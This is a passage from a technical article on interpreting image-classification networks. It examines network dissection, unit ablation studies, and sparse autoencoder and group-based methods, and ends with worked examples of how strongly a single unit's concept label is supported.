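This is consistent with the AlexNet experiment, which changed only batch normalization. ResNet-152 is much deeper and wider than AlexNet and has shortcuts, and it might have had even more unique detectors without batch normalization. In the AlexNet variant, batch normalization acts directly on the conv5 units that dissection examines, whereas in res5c it acts only on the correction added to the copied value.

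GoogLeNet would be a useful third case, but it is unclear which version Zhou and colleagues dissected. They list only the name "GoogLeNet" and the training sets. The layer names on the project page by Bau and colleagues, inception_4e and inception_5b, fit the 2014 design, which has no batch normalization, but a version retrained with batch normalization could have the same names. Training one architecture, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50, with and without batch normalization and dissecting both would be a clearer test.

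### What the rotation test supports

Random directions are a weak baseline in a layer with 256 units. Suppose a concept has one ideal direction. Its cosine with a random direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation, is typically about 0.06. Even the best of 256 random directions would usually reach only about 0.18. A unit 60 degrees from the ideal direction has a cosine of 0.5, so it would match the concept much better than any of the random directions. It would still be far from the ideal direction, which a method that learns directions from labelled images might find.

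A unit can also match a concept better than random directions do without representing that concept alone. Suppose each unit in a 256-unit layer responds equally to two unrelated concepts. After a random rotation, each channel would combine all 256 units and therefore up to 512 concepts. The original units would match concepts much better than the rotated channels, so dissection would record a large drop even though every original unit was mixed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* also distinguishes between a unit that carries more information about something than a random direction does and a unit that stands for a single concept.

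The test also does not penalize duplicates, so a layer with many airplane detectors could lose as large a share of its unique detectors as a layer with one unit per concept.

Zhou and colleagues framed the test as a choice between two hypotheses, that concepts appear in typical directions or that training converges on a special set of axes that line up with concepts. An 80% drop rules out the first as a full account of AlexNet's conv5, but a layer whose units line up only partly with concepts would give the same kind of result. Bau and colleagues went further on the project page, writing that networks "do appear to learn axis-aligned decompositions". The test supports the narrower claim in Zhou and colleagues' abstract that the units are more interpretable than a random set of axes with equal power to classify images.

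## What happens when units are removed

A unit can outline airplanes well without affecting the network's output. Dissection doesn't measure how later layers use the unit's map. If every later weight on an airplane unit were zero, the unit would keep its label and its IoU. The later layers could also use the unit for something else, such as distinguishing metal from stone.

Freiesleben set two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must take away or change the concept's role in the prediction. Dissection tests only the first condition. Testing the second calls for ablation, in which researchers set a unit's output to a fixed value, usually zero, leave the rest of the network alone and see how the predictions change.

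In the last convolutional layer of ResNet or GoogLeNet, we can work out the effect in advance from the weighted sum in the husky example. Setting unit *k* to zero changes the score for class *c* by

$$\Delta s_c = -\,w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$$

Removing a unit that averages 2 and has a weight of 0.5 for a class lowers that class's score by 1. Whether the answer changes depends on how far ahead the class was. In earlier layers, and in VGG and AlexNet, more layers with ReLUs follow, so researchers have to run the network to find out what removing a unit does.

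The damage also depends on the value at which a unit is fixed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, at least in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because many units are zero on most images. If a unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 1. Fixing it at 1 adds a little false evidence on nine images in ten, while fixing it at 0 leaves its output on those images unchanged.

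In a ResNet, setting a channel to zero after a block's addition removes both the block's correction and the value that the shortcut copied from the previous block. Setting only the correction to zero leaves the copied value in place, so a dog unit might still work almost as well as before.

### Groups that single removals miss

Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever the dog score is at least 6, and five dog units each add 2 to the score for a photograph:

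| Dog units removed | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | dog |
| 1 | 8 | dog |
| 2 | 6 | dog |
| 3 | 4 | not dog |

Removing any one or two of the five units would not change the answer, even though the five together supply the whole score. This holds whether the units are copies or variants, as long as all five are active on the photograph.

Recording the score instead of the answer would reveal the units here, because each removal lowers the score by 2. This doesn't always work. Suppose the next layer contains a "no dog" unit that computes ReLU(6 − *t*), where *t* is the sum of the five outputs. It outputs 0 when *t* is 10, 8 or 6, and becomes active only after the third removal. Anything that depends on the dog units only through this unit stays the same until then.

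Testing every possible group of units isn't practical, because a layer of 2,048 units has about 1.4 billion groups of three. Researchers therefore choose groups by the units' labels, by how much damage removing each unit alone causes, or at random.

Morcos and colleagues saw a threshold like the one in the example. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. The trained networks lost little accuracy on their training images as long as the share of units removed stayed below the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the real ones. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by copying information into several directions, but that training encourages only as many copies as it needs to do so.

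### Selective units and important units

If units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network relies on, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for every class scores 0.

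Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss. In the ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units were less important. The correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43 and came mostly from early layers. In the digit network, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.10. They warned that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

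Class selectivity isn't the same as matching a concept, though. Suppose a unit detects trees perfectly and responds to nothing else, and its activation averages 4 in half of 365 scene classes and 0 in the other half. Its class selectivity is only about (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their result doesn't show that concept detectors are unimportant.

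Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, raised a different objection. A network can lose most of its ability to recognise one class while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Their main example is unit 115 in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, which responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

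Such losses have little effect on overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes. An overall loss of 0.2 points is about 73 points summed over all the classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

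Picking out the worst-hit class somewhat exaggerates the damage. If removing a unit changed a few answers at random, so that a typical class gained or lost 1 point, the worst of 365 classes would still lose about 3. Drops of 15 to 50 points are much too large to arise this way, and the most damaged classes also fit the units' concepts.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it does more damage to the class most affected. A good match with a Broden concept also predicts this damage, though less strongly, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" helps identify several classes.

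A unit's concept scores help to predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. A simple classifier trained on units from three AlexNets correctly predicted this class for 38.7% of the units in two others, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. A unit's label therefore carries information about the unit's function, at least in AlexNet.

To study groups of units, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the remaining unit whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, averaged over the classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

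The evidence for ResNet is more limited. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, removing a unit generally harmed the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, but the results appear only as curves. Batch normalization may also make single units less important in ResNets. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing one unit did less harm to individual classes. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization made networks trained on CIFAR-10 much more robust to losing many units.

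### Removing twenty units or keeping only twenty

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt performance on a particular class in the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images, which avoids the bias of choosing units and measuring their effects on the same data.

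They scored each class by its balanced accuracy against all other classes, where guessing scores 50%. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against everything else | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

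Balanced accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units reduces that share to 28%, and removing 20 reduces it to 7%.

That conversion doesn't work for the network with only 20 units left, because this network gets almost every other class wrong and so may often answer "ski resort" for other scenes. The 77.7% shows that the 20 units hold most of the information needed to separate ski resorts from other scenes, but not that the network still makes the decision the same way.

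Bau and colleagues also found that units ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores with labelled concepts than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow and trees help to recognise many kinds of scene.

Part of the link could arise because a concept's size limits its IoU. A concept that fills half of every photograph in one of the 365 classes covers about 0.14% of all pixels, so with a 1% mask no unit can score above 0.14 on it, however useful the unit is.

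Adversarial attacks make tiny changes to an image so that a network gives a wrong answer. One attack changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom". It lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones the removal tests had found important to the original class or the new one. This supports the removal results because the attacks were designed to change the answer rather than any particular unit.

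The paper's main text gives removal results for only one classifier, VGG-16, though its supplement compares VGG-16's layers with those of AlexNet and ResNet. ResNet-152's last layer has four times as many units as VGG-16's and many more detectors per object, so its 20 most important units might account for less of the network's accuracy on a class.

Removing a unit also doesn't by itself show that the unit's label explains its importance. If the snow unit also responded to white walls, removing it could make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts because of the snow and hospital rooms because of the walls. A stricter test would set the unit to zero only where there is snow, and then only where there is none. If the label is right, the first change should account for nearly all of the drop in ski resort recognition.

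### Removing larger groups from ResNet-101

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from a ResNet and three other networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer by two measures:

- selectivity, the unit's average activation on the class minus its average on other classes;
- magnitude, its average activation on all images.

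They divided the layer's units into four equal bands by selectivity, then split each band into four equal groups by magnitude. This gave 16 groups, which would be 128 units each in a layer of 2,048. They removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

On average, removing the group of units with the highest selectivity and magnitude did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing most other groups did little damage. In ResNet-101, removing several other groups also did substantial damage, which suggests that its ability to recognise a class is spread over more kinds of units.

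Selectivity ignores the scale of a unit's activations, which may help explain why it alone predicted importance so poorly. Suppose one unit averages 3 on a class and 1 on the rest, while another averages 30 and 10. Both have a selectivity of 0.5 by Morcos and colleagues' formula. If the later weights are similar, removing the second unit changes the next layer's sums about ten times as much as removing the first.

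Hayne and colleagues also found groups of units that hold information the network doesn't seem to use. Some units are much less active for one class than for others, and a simple classifier trained on these units could identify that class accurately. But removing them did not affect how well the network itself recognized the class. Finding information about a concept in some units is therefore not enough to show that the network's answer depends on them.

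The ResNet-101 results cover only eight classes, and the published comparison averages over all layers. The groups are also too large to show how many units must be removed to cause the damage.

### Training networks with less selective units

Ablation removes units from a trained network, whose later layers have learned to work with every unit in place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research (2020)* points out that removing single units from such a network can't show whether having selective units is beneficial at all. Earlier experiments that removed many units together had suggested that selectivity helps slightly, but the single-unit results did not show this.

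Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term for the average selectivity of the units to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 20 times for each value of α:

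| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| 5 | above 0.35 | about 25% |

Reducing class selectivity by more than a third raised accuracy by 2 points in one network. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks. The ordinary networks therefore had more class selectivity than their accuracy required.

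The experiment shows that a ResNet can do without very selective units, but an ordinary ResNet may still use the ones it has. The experiment also didn't use concept labels. The tree detector with a selectivity of 0.33 would be under pressure to become less selective, but we don't know whether it would respond to fewer trees, respond to other things as well, or be replaced by a group of units.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had simply moved from single units to combinations of units. They searched each layer for the most selective combination and found that its selectivity generally fell too. But it stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers, which dissection studies mostly examine, so selective directions may survive there even when training makes single units less selective.

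### The prediction about 37 airplane units

Freiesleben predicted that removing all 37 airplane units would reduce ResNet's performance only slightly. He based this on experiments in which Zhou and colleagues removed single units. By his account, removing one unit lowered class accuracy by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

Those figures are weak evidence of what removing a group of units would do. A group can matter even when no single unit does, and removing groups from AlexNet and VGG-16 badly hurt performance on the chosen classes.

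These results don't refute the prediction either. The researchers chose those units because removing them did damage, whereas the 37 units share only a label. The groups were also a larger share of their layers, at 3.9% in both AlexNet (10 of 256 units) and VGG-16 (20 of 512). In res5c, 3.9% would be 80 units, and the 37 units are only 1.8%.

The closest comparison may be an experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures of churches. They chose 20 units by how well they matched trees, not by their effects. Removing these units reduced the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Removing a group of units chosen by label can therefore have a large effect, although almost half of the tree area remained. It is uncertain whether the same holds for a classifier.

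Freiesleben did not test his prediction, and none of the experiments above, which date from 2018 to 2022, removed a labelled group of units from ResNet-152. The necessary labels are easy to produce with *dissect_all.sh*, a script by Bau and colleagues that dissects five layers of a ResNet-152 trained on Places. The script uses a 1% mask, so it might not find exactly 37 airplane units.

Places has no "airplane" class, so the test would have to use scenes where airplanes are common, such as airfields, hangars and runways. Suppose "airfield" leads the next-best class by 2 points on a photograph, and each airplane unit contributes 0.1 more to "airfield" than to that class. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1.9. Removing all 37 puts "airfield" 1.7 points behind, which changes the prediction. If each unit contributed only 0.02 more, removing all 37 would still leave a lead of 1.26. For units in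 the last layer, anyone with the weights and activations could calculate this for every photograph.

A good test would also remove 37 random units with similar average activations, and would compare photographs with and without a visible airplane. The possible results have different meanings:

| Effect of removing the airplane units | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Aviation scenes hardly suffer | The network can recognise them without these units, as Freiesleben predicted |
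| Aviation scenes suffer, but so do most other classes | The units matter, but not especially for airplanes |
| Aviation scenes suffer, with or without a visible airplane | The units may detect something that often accompanies airplanes, such as tarmac |
| Mainly photographs with a visible airplane suffer | The network uses the units as airplane detectors |

The first result would need a follow-up, because the network might recognise an airfield by its runway and make little use of airplanes, or other units might still carry the information that an airplane is present. Training a simple classifier to detect airplanes from the remaining 2,011 units would show whether they carry that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers would then have to remove it from those units too.

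## Reading groups and directions instead of single units

A classifier that detects airplanes using a weighted sum of 2,011 units' activations can succeed even if no single unit detects airplanes well. The weights define a direction in the layer's activation space. If concepts often lie along directions that combine several units, researchers may learn more by looking for those directions, or for groups of units that work together, than by studying single units.

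### Net2Vec: one weighted sum per concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of units outlines a concept than the best single unit does. They started from dissection's masks, in which unit *k* counts as active only where it exceeds its own 0.5% threshold *T_k*. For each concept they then learned one weight per unit:

$$M(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(\mathbf{x}) > T_k]\Big)$$

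The indicator 𝟙 is 1 where the unit passes its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The combined mask contains every pixel where this value exceeds ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are +2 on a head unit, +1 on a fur unit and −1.5 on a carpet unit. A pixel where only the fur unit passes is in the mask. If the carpet unit passes there too, the sum is −0.5 and the pixel is not in the mask.

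Fong and Vedaldi did this for the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines, and scored the masks on images they had not used for learning. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, but no ResNet. The combination reached two to four times the IoU of the best single unit in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times in AlexNets trained without human labels. These scores cover only images that contain the concept, so they aren't comparable with dissection's.

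The number of units needed depends on the concept. In AlexNet's conv5, which has 256 units, the IoU stopped improving at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Some of the gain probably comes from covering more area rather than from representing the concept better. If grass covers 5% of the pixels, a unit whose mask covers 0.5% can't score above 0.10, even if the whole mask falls on grass. Eight such units with masks on different patches of grass could cover 4% of the pixels and score 0.80. This would also help explain why colours, which cover the most pixels, need the most units. Giving the best single unit a looser threshold, so that its mask covers more pixels, would help separate the two explanations.

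Combining units doesn't always help. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts, compared with 91.6% in conv1. Most of the exceptions had fewer than 100 training images or were very small objects, so the learned weights were unreliable.

For 82% of concepts in conv5, a unit's individual IoU still correlated significantly with its weight in the sum. But a unit often helps represent several concepts. Unit 66, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

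Net2Vec needs labelled examples of every concept. It also shows only that a layer contains information about the concept, and Hayne and colleagues found that the network may not use that information.

### Sparse autoencoders: directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder proposes directions without a list of concepts. Researchers train this second network on the activations of the layer they want to read, leaving the layer itself unchanged. In a convolutional layer, the input **x** is usually the list of all the units' values at one position of the map. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

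$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j$$

The encoder turns the units' values into a longer list of features, **h**. The decoder estimates the original values from those features. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in that estimate, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time.

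In the earlier example, two units represent dogs, cars and snow, and snow activates both. The decoder could rebuild the snow pattern (1, 1) from a dog feature and a car feature, with a total strength of 2. If every decoder direction has length 1, a separate snow feature could rebuild it with a strength of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a snow feature, even though the layer has no snow unit. A common variant, called top-*k*, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features at each position.

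Unlike a unit, which is part of the network, a feature exists only in the autoencoder. Researchers choose how many features to have, usually several times the number of units. The decoder reproduces the layer's activations imperfectly, so the features miss some of the layer's activity. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to subtract its decoder pattern from the layer's activations and rerun the later layers.

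### Results on InceptionV1 and ResNet-50

The autoencoder that recovered the missing curve detectors also helped explain units that had been hard to interpret. Unit 359 in module 3b of InceptionV1 responds to curves at two very different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* traced this response mainly to three features, one for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This suggests that the double-curve feature was a by-product of a weak penalty, but it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the penalty its user chooses.

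Some features in 3b had up to 80% of their positive weight on units from the 5 × 5 branch, and others had almost none there. Many were spread over several branches, so reading GoogLeNet one branch at a time would miss parts of them. The paper presents these results as examples, not as a count of how often autoencoders improve on units.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moves on to modules 4a to 4e, the last of which dissection also examined. Its autoencoders have 16 times as many features as inputs and allow 32 to be active at once. Features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch of 4b often responded to animals in a particular pose, and those in 4d and 4e to particular species. In one chain, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b both feed an animal-face feature in 4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and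 dog legs in 4d. These are also selected examples.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues compared the 256 units in an early layer (the first stage) of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with directions found by several methods. They scored each unit or direction by how similar its five most activating images were, as measured by another network. Directions from *k*-means, which sorts activations into clusters, scored higher than both the units and the directions from the sparse autoencoder. The *k*-means directions averaged −0.0159 and the sparse autoencoder's averaged −0.0188, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

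Using 128 directions worked about as well as using 512, though one might expect more directions to help if the advantage came from superposition. An untrained network also showed a gap between units and clusters, so the gap doesn't prove that training placed concepts along those directions. One likely reason is that even random filters respond similarly to images with similar colours, and *k*-means picks up such similarities. Consistent with this, the advantage was largest for colour and smaller for class labels.

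In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained two ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random weights and matched units between them, then did the same with autoencoder features. In the last block, features matched better than units did, as we would expect if both networks had learned similar features but distributed them differently over their units. In a middle layer, features matched worse than units. The last-block measurements come from the channels inside the block, before its final 1 × 1 convolution, so they don't directly describe the 2,048 units that dissection labels.

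Work in 2026 has concentrated on vision transformers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with human labels such as "striped belly". For each label, they started a group with the feature that best matched the labelled images. They then kept adding the feature that best matched the images still uncovered, until the overall match stopped improving. These groups consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature did. Net2Vec found the same for units, so switching from units to features doesn't remove the need to look for groups.

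### Do the features belong to the network?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different features. Two autoencoders for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them, although they differed only in their random starting weights. If the features were real parts of the network's computation, both autoencoders should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

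In reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features had little effect individually, and together they reflected structure that did reappear. For example, two runs might learn the same plane containing two fur textures but different axes within it, so their individual features would differ.

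Another response was to build a more stable autoencoder. "Archetypal" autoencoders, designed for vision models, restrict each direction to a blend of real activations, and their developers reported much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the runs in that comparison started from the same directions, which might explain why they agreed.

Simple baselines raise a different doubt. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. On language models, these versions did almost as well as fully trained ones:

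| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

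Klotz and colleagues offer a partial answer for vision. They made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they evaluated, only this test and their matching score reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. However, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders are harder to distinguish from trained ones than entirely untrained autoencoders are, and the new tests have not yet been tried on them.

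*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of interpretability for vision autoencoders disagree. It tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and image collection. Each autoencoder accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from captions of image patches and used it to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Captions leave out visual detail, which may explain some of the low scores.

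### The same three problems again

Klotz and colleagues describe "splitting", in which several features share one concept, and "composition", in which one feature merges concepts that tend to occur together. In "absorption", a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a dog feature might not respond to poodles because a poodle feature does. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, larger autoencoders matched more labels but responded less reliably when an attribute changed, and moderate sizes worked best.

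Many features may never be active. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder trained on a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million features were ever active. To reduce the problem, he used the top-*k* method and made the decoder's weights mirror the encoder's. Longon and colleagues had to discard less than about 3% of their features. But Cirillo and colleagues point out that the features may not include the concept a reader cares about.

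Some mixing follows from geometry, because a ReLU feature is active on only one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single feature can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. If other dogs surround the puppies in this space, any feature active on every puppy must also be active on some other dogs. Requiring several features to be active together can isolate an enclosed region, but even that fails if some of the other dogs lie among the puppies.

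### NeurFlow: groups of the network's own units

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, kept the network's own units and changed only the way they read them. For a class such as "bee", their method works backwards from the output:

1. Collect the 50 image patches that most activate a target unit, beginning with the output unit for the class.
2. Score every unit in the previous layer by its contribution to the target on those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest effects.
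3. Repeat this for each unit kept, layer by layer.
4. Sort each unit's patches into clusters of similar content, and group units that have similar clusters.

Because step 4 compares clusters, a mixed unit can belong to several groups. For example, a unit that responds to petals and bees could be in both a petal group and a bee group.

To check that the chosen units matter, Cao and colleagues removed them from ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet for 50 random classes, and compared this with removing equal numbers of random units. Removing the chosen units always did more damage. In GoogLeNet's layer 5a, it cut accuracy on those classes to almost zero, while removing random units had hardly any effect. Keeping only the chosen units also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

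This is good evidence that a small set of units carries much of the information about each class, but weaker evidence for the grouping. The method picks units for their influence, so removing them should do more damage than removing random units, however they are grouped. A better test of the groups would compare removing one group with removing equally influential units taken from several groups.

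The bee example comes closer to such a test. In the last block of ResNet-50, NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. On photographs that the network had wrongly classified as bees, removing the petal or background group changed the classification, while removing random units made little difference. The photographs whose bee score fell most after removing a group also showed the content that group represented. The network relied partly on flowers and leaves to recognise bees, much as the husky network might rely on snow.

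NeurFlow scores whether a group's concept is present by taking the geometric mean of the units' activations, each divided by that unit's maximum. This score works less well when the units detect different variants of the concept, because one weakly active unit can lower it sharply. Four units at 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.60 but a geometric mean of only 0.27. A group containing units for left-facing and right-facing dogs would therefore score low on nearly every dog.

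### What a report on one unit should contain

Reading groups doesn't make single units useless, but it does mean that a claim about one unit should include its neighbours. A careful report would give:

- the unit's best IoU, with the mask size, the image collection and, if possible, the share of pixels the concept covers;
- its rival labels, meaning the next-best concepts and whatever activates it at middle strengths;
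- the other units in the layer with the same label;
- its activity rate, the share of positions where its output is above zero;
- the effect of removing it alone, and of removing all the units with its label, compared with removing similarly active random units.

Take the claim "unit 924 of res5c detects trains". The evidence is an IoU of 0.293 in a ResNet-152 trained on Places365, the highest of the thirty scores that Bau and colleagues show on their project page. How good a match that is depends on how common trains are in the labelled images. With a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the possibilities include:

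| Share of pixels that trains cover | Share of the mask that lies on trains | Share of the train area inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 32% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 45% |
| 1% | 68% | 34% |
| 1.7% | almost 100% | 29% |

An average object label occurs in 491 of Broden's roughly 60,000 images. If trains also appear in 491 images and fill a third of each one, they cover about 0.27% of the dataset's pixels. The mask would then include about two thirds of the train area, but almost two thirds of the mask would fall outside the trains.

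That makes the other labels the unit might match important. The rest of the mask could cover the sky around trains because the map is coarse, or buses and tracks because the unit responds to them too. The scores released with the dissection code include only the unit's best match in each category, so they would reveal a matching part or material but not a second object, such as "bus". Finding a second object requires running the code again.

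Unit 2001 is also a train detector, and there may be others, since this network averages 9.2 detectors per matched object. The project page doesn't give unit 924's activity rate. If the unit were active at 40% of positions, the label would be based on only one eightieth of its activity.

The page has no removal results for the unit either. The test suggested for the 37 airplane units would work here too, using scenes such as railroad tracks and station platforms. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the claim that the strongest activations of unit 924 overlap with trains far more than chance would predict, and that at least one other unit in the layer has the same label.
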